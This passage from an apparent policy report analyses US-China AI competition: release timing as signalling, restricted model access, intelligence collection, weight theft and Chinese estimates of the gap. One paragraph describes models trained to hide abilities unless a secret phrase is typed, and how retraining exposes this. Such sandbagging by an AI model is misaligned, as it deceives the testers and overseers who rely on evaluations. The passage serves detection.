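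The other evidence for a government role is a symposium that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended with Premier Li Qiang. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that DeepSeek released R1 around noon, shortly before the symposium. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) highlights the event and claims that the company's government ties could explain its rapid progress. Radio Free Asia is funded by the US government, so it has an interest of its own.

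An invitation to the symposium is weak evidence of close ties. Premier Li was collecting comments on his annual report, and the other guests included bankers, a librarian and a champion gymnast. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* records a similar meeting on 19 January the next year, attended by the founder of MiniMax, another AI company. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* describes DeepSeek as unnoticed in China until then. If so, officials are less likely to have planned its launch around the US presidential inauguration.

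Liang may have wanted to release R1 before he met the premier, or before the Lunar New Year holiday at the end of the month. Noon in Beijing was 11 p.m. on 19 January in Washington, 13 hours before Trump took the oath. If DeepSeek wanted to attract attention in Washington, it chose a poor moment, and markets didn't react until a week later. The case for deliberate timing is weaker than for Huawei's phone, and Allen's argument shows only that the date suited Beijing.

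Some model launches will fall close to political events by chance. Suppose Chinese companies release 25 notable models a year, and analysts would see political meaning in any launch within a day of 15 events, such as summits, hearings and new export rules. If these three-day windows don't overlap, they cover 45 days, or about 12 percent of the year, so about three launches would fall within them by chance. DeepSeek's release of V4 a day after a White House accusation could easily be one of these coincidences.

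R1 was a convincing demonstration, whatever the reason for its release date, because its weights were open and others could test DeepSeek's claim about the model's ability.

### Mythos Preview with restricted access

Anthropic openly explained why it was revealing Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026, six weeks after staff began using it. Anthropic (2026) said the model's abilities could reshape cybersecurity, and gave access to companies that could use it to protect important software. Willison (2026), an independent developer, judged this reasonable in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system.

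Anthropic may also have meant the announcement for Beijing. According to the summary *Project Glasswing*, the company wrote that America and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead", and it had discussed the model's hacking abilities with American officials. But Anthropic could equally have used this language to persuade Washington that it was on the government's side.

Anthropic did not fully control when the model became public. Fortune (2026) reported its existence in March after a data leak, so by April the company could choose only how much more to say.

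Restricting access also had commercial advantages. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that once a leading model is public, open models, mainly from China, copy it and drive down its value. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve many customers, as some suspected, it would also have given up little revenue by holding the model back.

These motives don't mean Anthropic invented the danger. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that security experts took the model's abilities seriously, although some doubted the most alarming claims. A desire to warn defenders explains most of what Anthropic did, and there is little evidence that Beijing was the main audience.

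The case also shows why a similar Chinese model might stay secret. Software flaws are easy to repair once the software's owners know about them, and a model that finds many new ones would give a government that wanted to attack a rare advantage. By Green and Long's conditions, that government should not reveal the model. Anthropic wanted the flaws fixed, so the purpose of its programme was to tell the software's owners about them.

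### What a demonstration gives away

Green and Long mainly worry that when a state reveals a weapon, its rival will find a way to counter it. In AI, a rival is more likely to build something similar. A demonstration proves that the capability is possible, so other companies can see that the effort is worthwhile. Geopolitechs notes that OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length, only four months before R1. It argues that Chinese teams can repeat foreign advances cheaply because others have already shown what works.

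By contrast, eight years after Brown announced American stealth, the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter it. The comparison is rough because AI companies also exchange staff and published ideas, but it shows how quickly the advantage from an AI demonstration can shrink.

R1's release in turn encouraged others to imitate it. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* traces much of the growth in Chinese open models in 2025 to that release. DeepSeek may have wanted this, since an open model gains influence when others build on it, but it would be a disadvantage for a government trying to preserve a lead.

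Rivals can also copy an AI model through distillation, by training on its outputs, whereas they can't build a fighter jet by watching one fly past. Announcing a model without giving access to it prevents this copying, but may still increase the risk of theft. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that Mythos gave thieves much more reason to steal Anthropic's weights.

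Anthropic partly restricted Fable 5 when it released the model to the public, using safeguards that secretly weakened its help with developing frontier AI. After complaints, Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. This change helps honest researchers, and it would help a Chinese institute trying to measure Fable's abilities. But it also lets a company trying to copy the model learn which requests to disguise.

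Restricting access may not have preserved the advantage for long, at least in hacking, if GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview four months after its announcement.

### Statements about the rival

Companies also send signals when they talk about the other country. These statements are often cheap talk, and the speaker usually wants something from the listener.

| Speaker | Claim | What the speaker could gain |
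|---|---|---|
| American developer | China is close behind | Lighter regulation, public support, tighter controls on Chinese rivals |
| American developer | Our models are far ahead | Customers and investors |
| American chipmaker | China will catch up anyway | Permission to sell more chips there |
| Chinese developer | Chip controls are holding us back | State money, or a larger share of scarce chips |
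| Chinese developer | We have caught up | Customers, investors and official prestige |

In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI warned that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. That November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China would win the AI race. Nvidia was then seeking permission to sell more advanced chips there. Both companies gained by stressing China's strength, although they wanted different policies.

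A claim that serves the speaker's interests can still be true. Geopolitechs reports that in December 2024 OpenAI suggested DeepSeek was only about six months behind. OpenAI could have gained from exaggerating the threat, but the next month DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. An analyst should therefore consider a speaker's motives when deciding how much independent evidence to look for, but should not reject the claim because of them.

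Chinese companies have reasons to say they are weak as well as to claim they have caught up. Sinocism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Liang told Premier Li at their January 2025 meeting that American chip restrictions were still a bottleneck. Allen thought R1 was meant to send the opposite message. Li could direct state resources to DeepSeek, so Liang had a reason to complain. But his complaint also supported the American case for export controls, which would be odd if he wanted Washington to think they had failed.

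DeepSeek's admission in April 2026 that it was short of chips makes his complaint more believable, because admitting this risked driving customers to competitors. Public statements by Chinese lab leaders in January 2026 that the gap might be widening are harder to judge, because they could have been honest assessments or requests for help.

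## Intelligence collection on a rival's AI work

Companies and governments choose which signals to send, but intelligence agencies also collect information that their targets would rather keep secret. The agencies rarely disclose what they have learned about AI companies, so the public record consists mostly of failures, prosecutions and complaints. The limits of each collection method are easier to work out than what the agencies have learned, because those limits depend on the traces that AI development leaves.

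The table gives rough ratings of what each method can reveal about a closed laboratory when it works.

| Method | Amount of computing | Timing | People | Training methods | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications and job advertisements | Some | Little | Good | Some | Some |
| Testing released models | Little | Little | None | Little | Good |
| Satellite images and power use | Good | Some | None | None | None |
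| Chip purchases | Good | Some | Little | None | None |
| Intercepted communications | Some | Good | Good | Some | Some |
| Human sources | Some | Good | Good | Good | Some |
| Cyber intrusion | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |

### Open sources and released models

Public documents can reveal a lot about organisations that don't mean to inform foreigners. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) used patents, academic papers, military newspapers and purchasing records to examine how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses generative AI in intelligence work. She found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry purchasing documents by late May 2025, though some came from the same documents. The earliest was from February, a month after DeepSeek released R1.

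The records contained less information about how the PLA used the models. Haver identified only three likely attempts to buy generative AI for intelligence work, and 15 more that she couldn't confirm. Patents have a similar weakness, because they describe a design without showing whether it works.

Job advertisements can show that a company wants engineers who can train models on Huawei chips, months before any such model appears. They don't show whether the project succeeded. A company can hide its plans by recruiting privately or writing vague advertisements, and it can stop its researchers from publishing. But sudden silence can also reveal a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Silence would be a weaker clue today, since leading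 American AI companies already publish little about how they train their models.

Testing a released model shows what it can do, but not what its developer has since built. A developer could also train a model to do badly on certain tests unless the user types a secret phrase. In experiments with such models, a little further training usually restored the hidden ability. Testers therefore have a better chance of catching this trick in an open-weight model, which they can retrain, than in a closed one.

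### Buildings, power and chips

Satellite images can show a data centre's size, cooling equipment and electricity substation, and a series of images can show how fast it is being built. Analysts can use the power supply to estimate how many chips are inside. A site drawing 100 megawatts would hold about 70,000 chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, which is about right for Nvidia's H100. At the average speed of DeepSeek's chips when training V3, the site's chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day, enough to complete V4-Pro's main training run in five days, or GPT-5's in about a month if Epoch's speculative estimate is right.

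A data centre used for training AI models would look the same from above if it spent the whole year answering customers' questions. Detailed power readings might help distinguish the two uses, because a large training run makes thousands of chips start and pause together. But operators have reason to smooth out these swings anyway, because they strain the grid. An analyst who assumes that a building contains Nvidia chips will overestimate its computing power if the chips are less efficient Chinese ones. A company that wants to hide the scale of its work can spread its chips over several ordinary buildings, generate its own electricity or rent computing abroad.

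Chip purchases can show how much computing a company will have before it has installed the chips. Customs records, export licences and suppliers' accounts all help, but counting licences can overstate supply because the approved chips may not have been delivered. In mid-2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but that none had arrived because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic suppliers.

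Smuggling causes analysts to undercount China's chips. Smugglers use front companies and false labels, and investigators know only about the shipments they find, so nobody can measure the total directly. Even small shipments can matter, since the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would fit in 256 standard servers.

### Intercepts, spies and hackers

Intercepted messages can reveal things that can't be learned from watching a building, such as a planned release date, an argument over a failed training run or a boast about a test score. But staff may not know how good their model is, and managers exaggerate to each other as well as to the public. Targets can also encrypt their messages or talk in person. American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging after Chinese hackers broke into US telephone companies, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models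 is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

A human source inside a company can explain why it chose a method and what it tried before. That makes people the best source on failed experiments, which companies seldom publish. But an employee may know only one part of a project, and a source who wants money or a visa has a reason to exaggerate the importance of the information. Companies can protect themselves by limiting what each employee knows, and governments can limit foreign contact. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

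Hackers who get into a company's network may be able to see everything on it, including code, schedules and test results. They could learn how good a model is from an internal table of scores, without stealing the model itself. However, they may not reach work on isolated computers, and a company that discovers an intruder can plant false files. Hackers also need experts who can tell an important experiment from the hundreds that failed.

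### Why algorithms are harder to see than buildings

A model's quality depends on how much computing its developer used and how well the developer used it. Researchers often combine the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose analysts estimate from a site's power supply that a company used 10²⁵ operations, give or take 25 percent. They also think its methods are between one and four times as efficient as a known older method. Its effective compute could be from 0.75 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵, nearly a sevenfold range. If better images of the site removed all the uncertainty about the number of operations, a fourfold range would remain because of the uncertainty about the company's methods.

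A large data centre is easier to observe than an algorithm because it stays in one place and needs land, a grid connection, suppliers and many workers. An algorithm may take up a few pages, and the people who understand it can work in an ordinary office. A company may not know how valuable an idea is until it has tried it in a large training run, so even a well-placed spy could report the idea too early or ignore it.

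Visiting the site doesn't solve the problem either. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is.

An observer looking for large buildings could miss an important model such as DeepSeek's V3, whose chips needed only about three megawatts by the same power estimate.

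### What changed after DeepSeek

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said America's intelligence agencies were "caught off guard" by DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He said they had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and that their penetration of Chinese technology companies was "still quite low". Warner's committee oversees the agencies and can see classified work, so his account is better evidence than Graylin's unsourced claim that neither government anticipated DeepSeek.

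The agencies could have expected a strong model without a spy, though. DeepSeek had already offered a preview of R1 and published its V3 report, and OpenAI had estimated that the company was only about six months behind. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that, according to later analysis, simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted R1's performance. Better access to Chinese companies might have revealed R1's release date, but officials' inattention to public evidence was probably a larger part of the failure.

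The clearest change was in testing. In 2025 the Trump administration assigned CAISI to assess American and rival AI systems and the state of international competition, and told it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Washington now has a regular measurement of the gap between the two countries' public models, but not of the true gap. The Hindustan Times article reports that in July 2025 the administration also ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to compare regularly how fast America and its rivals adopt AI for national security. That order concerns how models are used, not how good they are.

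Congress treated DeepSeek mainly as a security risk. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Another section keeps DeepSeek off intelligence agencies' systems. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to draft initial standards, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. These bans may stop American data from reaching China, but they don't help Washington learn about Chinese models.

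Other parts of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) come closer to collection, including sections on a mission manager for China and on a strategy for sharing intelligence about emerging technologies. Another section covers a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese biotechnology. These estimates are the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgements, and no section title mentions one for AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* highlights a steering committee of senior officials on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking, but the committee's job is to set policy.

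Congress may have secretly funded more collection. The act lists the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule, which the president may publish only in limited circumstances. The public text is therefore weak evidence of how much the agencies now spend on intelligence about Chinese AI.

Public assessments have stayed vague. In December 2025, 11 months after the release of R1, the Pentagon told Congress that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to displace America as the global leader by 2030, but gave no estimate of the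 gap. Director of National Intelligence Gabbard spent one sentence on China's standing in AI when she presented the assessment to senators (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026).

The agencies may have a precise estimate in their classified reports, but outsiders can't tell, including companies and foreign governments that have to guess what Washington believes.

### What agencies may learn from American companies

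To measure the gap, Washington also needs to know about American companies' internal models, but its intelligence agencies can't simply spy on those companies. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, limits what the agencies may collect about "United States persons", a term that includes most companies incorporated in the country. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order before the government targets an American's communications for intelligence purposes, and the court must see evidence that the target is working for a foreign power. The National Security Agency may therefore be free to intercept a Chinese engineer's conversations in Hangzhou about DeepSeek's next model, but not an OpenAI engineer's conversations in San Francisco about GPT.

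Companies can voluntarily tell the government about their models, and they often do. They also sell models to the agencies, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a customer doesn't automatically learn about models that are still in training, and commercial relationships can break down. The Cipher Brief reports that after Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

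The government has also tried to compel disclosure through President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order never required companies to run particular tests or report particular abilities. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. If Epoch's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5's training would have fallen below the reporting threshold.

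According to a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Chinese hackers who break into an American company might learn more about its strongest models than American national security officials know.

### Theft of American laboratories' secrets

The best-proven case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged in 2024. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files he took described the chips and software behind Google's AI data centres, not a finished model. The verdict means the jury believed he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but it doesn't show that the government directed him.

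Other incidents are less clear. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had blocked emails with malicious attachments sent to its employees by a group it suspected of being based in China. Outsiders have only the company's account of who sent them and why. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw discussions of how its AI worked. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government, so the breach is poor evidence of Chinese spying.

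The security company CrowdStrike found that China-related hacking activity rose 150 percent in 2024, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, but that figure covers many industries and doesn't measure hacking of AI work specifically. None of these cases involves the theft of a frontier model's weights. The distillation campaigns that American agencies allege would instead copy models through the companies' public services.

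The article argues that internal models will nevertheless become a prime target. They are stronger than public ones, and some can speed up AI research itself. A thief could also distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, which would reduce the effect of export controls. If a Chinese company trails the public frontier by eight months and an American company has had its next model internally for two months, stealing that model would gain the Chinese company roughly ten months of progress, at least until it needed a successor.

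The argument is plausible, although its author wants the government to help companies with security and so has reason to stress the danger. The difficulty of stealing the weights unnoticed depends partly on their size. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three hours, but a thief who kept to ten megabits per second to avoid notice would need 13 days. A company that watches and limits outgoing traffic can therefore make such theft much harder. Those measures would do little to protect a page of test scores, which would be enough for Beijing to estimate the true gap.

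### Fake evidence for open-source analysts

Chinese military researchers worry that rivals will feed them false information. Haver describes a November 2023 article in which researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned that competitors could use generative AI to create fake technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. A year later, researchers at a Chinese police university warned of "false information pollution" that could disrupt work with open sources.

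These articles show what Chinese analysts fear, but they aren't evidence of what Chinese agencies do. Haver infers that China could use the same methods against the West, noting that it has already taken steps to counter foreign collection from open sources and that a state-owned weapons institute sought a patent on using OpenAI's video generator, Sora, for "cognitive warfare". This is reasonable evidence of interest and ability, but she doesn't document any case of China planting fake technical documents to mislead Western analysts. Her evidence also concerns military intelligence in general, not estimates of China's AI progress.

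A forger would have most success with documents whose claims nobody can test directly, such as a leaked training log from an internal model. Analysts would have to check whether the company had bought enough chips, whether its power use had changed and whether the researchers named in the log worked there. The forger might not control those other records, though generative AI makes it easier to fake several documents that agree.

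Forgeries can also do damage by making analysts doubt genuine documents. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has made a breakthrough. If it has, there is a 50 percent chance that a genuine document will leak. If it hasn't, there is a 1 percent chance that a convincing forgery will appear. Analysts who see a document that could be either should raise their estimate of a breakthrough to about 85 percent. If forgeries become ten times as likely, the same document should raise their estimate only to about 36 percent.

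PLA researchers also distrust AI for intelligence analysis. In June 2024, a team that had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military use wrote that current language models made up too much information to be used directly on open-source intelligence. Haver warns that if the PLA trains models on reports that fit Communist Party ideology, those models could reinforce its intelligence services' reported tendency to assume the worst of foreigners.

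### A separate unit to track a rival

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dedicated unit to track rivals' AI progress, mainly China's, as part of a hypothetical project in which the American government took control of AGI development. The unit would monitor data centres' energy use through grid data, study how far smuggling undermines export controls, and keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. It would also plan for crises such as the theft of an American model or an American pause. The government could pay think tanks to do the work that can rely on public sources.

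The unit would be separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify moving faster. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that mistaken estimates of rivals' progress led the Manhattan Project to take more risks than it should have. Separation is a sensible protection, but the unit would still have a motive to exaggerate if its budget depended on the perceived threat from China.

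Separating the tracking unit from the people who build frontier models could also make its estimates worse, because the builders are often the best judges of whether a Chinese paper matters. In discussing how the project should measure its own risks, Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 US National Research Council report warning that fully separating the people who assess risks from those who manage them could inhibit communication. The tracking unit would face the same problem. It could hold regular meetings with the builders, as she suggests for the risk assessors, but the builders could use those meetings to press their case.

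Secrecy would cause considerable problems. The unit would have to store information about both American internal models and Chinese ones, so a hacker who broke in could learn how strong America's best models are and how much Washington knows about China's. The government could limit access to a few people, but then fewer experts could challenge a bad estimate. If officials used a secret estimate to argue that America could or could not safely slow down, neither the public nor most of Congress could check it.

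American companies would also have to trust the unit with their most valuable secrets, and they might hold some back because the government is their customer and sometimes their opponent in court. An aggressive search for spies could drive away Chinese-born researchers, on whom American laboratories rely heavily. Beijing might respond to more American collection by telling its companies to publish less, and Washington would then lose the technical reports and open weights it has learned most from.

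## How Chinese officials and analysts assess American AI progress

The Chinese government has to assess American companies that publish little about their methods and don't release some of their best models. The most specific public statements from China about America's lead come from people who work at AI laboratories. Officials have said more about the dangers of American models than about the size of that lead.

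### The January 2026 meeting in Beijing

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek did not attend. During a panel, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question". Pressed for a number, he said 20 percent and added that even this was very optimistic, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

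English versions of Lin's answer differ slightly. Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) also gives 20 percent, but Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent". eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) makes a more important change by attributing an estimate of less than 20 percent to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups together, although Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, had told the panel that the probability was "quite high". eWeek reports his optimism further down, but a reader who stopped early would think the panel had agreed.

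Lin's 20 percent is a forecast of who will lead around 2030, so it doesn't measure how far behind Chinese companies were in January. A company could have a one-in-five chance of taking the lead whether it was two months or a year behind.

Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu and teaches at Tsinghua, said that Chinese open models might make people think China had overtaken America, but that the gap "might still be widening". In ChinaTalk's translation, his reason is that American models are mostly "closed-source". In eWeek's version, which relies on the South China Morning Post, his reason is that America has many models it hasn't released to the public.

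If Tang meant closed models that are on sale, which anyone with an account can test, he was warning people not to judge China by rankings of open models. If he meant unreleased models, he was saying that the true gap could be growing while the public gap shrank. Geopolitechs summarises his view more mildly, saying that the gap "may not have narrowed". ChinaTalk worked from a transcript posted by a Chinese technology account and cut it by about half, so some context is missing.

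If Tang meant unreleased models, his remark gained some support about six weeks later, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. But he gave no figure and no evidence about any particular American model, so his remark was a reasonable guess about how closed companies behave.

### Why they thought America was ahead

Lin's main reason was compute. He estimated that America had ten to 100 times as much as China. Epoch's ratio of seven to one is below that range, while the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to one for top laboratories falls within it. Lin also said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while serving customers takes up most of what Chinese companies have.

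This could make the gap in research compute much larger than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American company has 16 times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese company can spare only a tenth. The American company then has 80 times as much research compute (8 ÷ 0.1). The shares are invented, but they show how Lin's upper figures could be right for research compute even if they are too high for total compute.

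Lin thought a shortage of chips had some benefits, because it forces companies to design their algorithms and computing systems together, while richer companies can waste chips on models that turn out to be useless. In 2021, Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still use the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in three years. Lin didn't know, so he couldn't tell them what to build for. The industry still uses Transformers, and he regrets not pushing the chip team harder.

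Yao agreed that chips were a problem, especially because Chinese companies struggle to obtain the lithography machines that print chip circuits. But he also blamed markets and research habits, saying that American businesses are more willing to pay for software and that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable. Once others have proved that a technique works, Chinese teams can reproduce it within months. DeepSeek's R1 fits this description well, as it came four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

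If Yao is right, the lag should stay at a few months while American companies improve known methods, but grow when one of them finds a new one. An analyst who measured the lag when no company had recently found a new method would underestimate how far China could fall behind. Yao thought the difference might not be large, however, since OpenAI had started this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023.

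### What they think America is building

At the January meeting, the speakers mostly described American AI as a contest for better research and paying customers. Yao said people in Silicon Valley widely accepted that the next step was "self-learning", in which a model keeps improving through use. He thought it had already begun, and said that Claude wrote 95 percent of the code for its own project. Asked which company was most likely to lead a new approach by 2027, he named OpenAI.

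Yao also explained why a modest difference in ability between models could matter a great deal to businesses. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks a day, and the best model gets nine right while a weaker one gets five. Finding and correcting the weaker model's mistakes takes time, so companies will pay much more for the better model. On this view, American companies could earn far more than Chinese ones from a lead of only a few months, and spend the money on more research.

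Lin admired Anthropic for working closely with business customers. He expected the next models to act for longer without instructions, and worried more about what they might do than what they might say.

Tang proposed judging the competition instead by "Intelligence Efficiency", meaning how much a model improves for each unit of resources spent. He doubted that spending another one or two billion dollars on scale was worthwhile if the improvement was small. A company with few chips would naturally prefer this measure. It is a sensible guide to spending, but a rival that spends wastefully can still have the stronger model, for example at finding software flaws.

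### DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that the model was three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning tests. People often repeat this estimate as if it covered the whole model. On those tests, V4 did better than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4, which was about two months old. By that comparison, V4 trailed by between two and four and a half months, so the upper end of DeepSeek's range is more cautious than its own scores suggest.

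DeepSeek was less confident about agentic work than about reasoning. Its internal tests placed V4 above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, implying a lag of at least five months. Part of the disagreement with CAISI, which estimated a lag of about eight months, therefore comes from applying a figure for reasoning to everything the model does. ChinaTalk also wrote that the lag felt longer than DeepSeek's estimate.

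The table shows six of the 22 tests on which DeepSeek compared V4 with American models. Higher is better on all of them. The figures are percentages except for the two ratings.

| Test | Skill | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | No score | 3168 | 3052 | 3206 |
| Apex | Very hard maths | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 38.3 |
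| SimpleQA-Verified | Recalling facts | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 | 57.9 |
| CorpusQA | Questions about very long texts | 71.7 | No score | 53.8 | 62.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Working through a command line | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| GDPval-AA (rating) | Professional office work | 1619 | 1674 | 1314 | 1554 |

The best American model changes from test to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalls facts far better than the other two American models but has the lowest rating for office work. A Chinese analyst who compares V4 with the best American score on each test will see a bigger gap than one who compares it with any single American model. Only three of the 22 tests, all in programming contests or maths, put V4 ahead of every American model that had a score.

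DeepSeek's method probably favoured V4 a little. On maths tests it gave V4 a special prompt to draw out deeper reasoning, while its standard prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer. DeepSeek also used its own software to test V4's coding. If the American models would have done better with similar tailoring, DeepSeek underestimated them.

Even so, in launching its most important model, DeepSeek had little to gain by admitting that it trailed at all. It also published the scores on which V4 did much worse than its rivals. Its report is better evidence of how a Chinese laboratory sees the frontier than a general claim to have caught up would be.

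### How Chinese laboratories learn about American models

Much of what Chinese companies know about American models comes from using them. DeepSeek ran Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself on tests with very long texts so that every model faced the same conditions. It left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of its queries. OpenAI may have been blocking DeepSeek, but ordinary overload is an equally good explanation, since DeepSeek also left gaps in its results for two Chinese models whose services were too busy.

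Yao noted that people in China may not be able to use Claude. DeepSeek's tests show that such restrictions don't stop a determined company, although they may make testing slower and less reliable. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026 of passing some of their users' requests to Claude. If the accusation is true, the companies could see how Claude handled real questions, which is better evidence of its usefulness than a benchmark score. A university researcher or an official without such access would have to rely more on published scores and other people's accounts.

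American defences against copying also make measurement harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and that developers now obscure their models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Testers can still score the final answer, but without the reasoning it is harder to tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the solution, and to learn how its developer trained it. If an American company secretly gives a suspected copier a weaker model, as American agencies have recommended, the final answers will also be misleading.

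American system cards describe a model's abilities but give Chinese readers little information about its training. Rankings are easier to read, but Yao thought people in China paid too much attention to them. He said that Claude may not rank first on programming tests, yet everyone knows it is one of the most usable models. Someone in Beijing who judged Anthropic by its rankings could therefore underrate it.

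People who have worked in America can correct some of these errors. Yao had worked at OpenAI, so he had a better idea than an outsider of how its researchers choose problems. But he can't know what OpenAI has trained since he left, and a former employee may be legally bound to keep its methods secret.

Lin mentioned talking with American companies that sell access to models, which were surprised by how many tokens their customers used for coding. He said Chinese customers had not yet reached that level of demand. From these conversations he could learn how much American businesses rely on the models, which no benchmark measures, but not how OpenAI or Anthropic trains them.

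### After Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra

The public mood changed in the summer of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, which compares models' answers, within hours of its launch in July. It was the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Alibaba then previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which it called the most powerful model in the series. Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* quoted Poe Zhao, an analyst in Beijing who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, as saying that China now seemed to have "a repeatable system for producing models close to the global frontier".

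Zhao's view is compatible with Lin's. In January, Yao described a system that reliably produces models close to the frontier, and such a system need never produce the leading one. The chip shortage also continued. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) described an industry still working around its limited compute. The report drew partly on visits to that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

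The excitement over rankings also faded quickly. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and by mid-month K3 had dropped well down Artificial Analysis's index.

On 9 October, the state newspaper China Daily claimed that the gap between American and Chinese AI had reached a record low of around 3 percent. It credited DeepSeek's advances and said a wider group of Chinese developers was increasingly matching them. The figure probably comes from Robert Lea's LiveBench calculation. If so, the newspaper was giving Chinese readers a foreign analyst's estimate, based on a single benchmark, as a measure of the whole competition.

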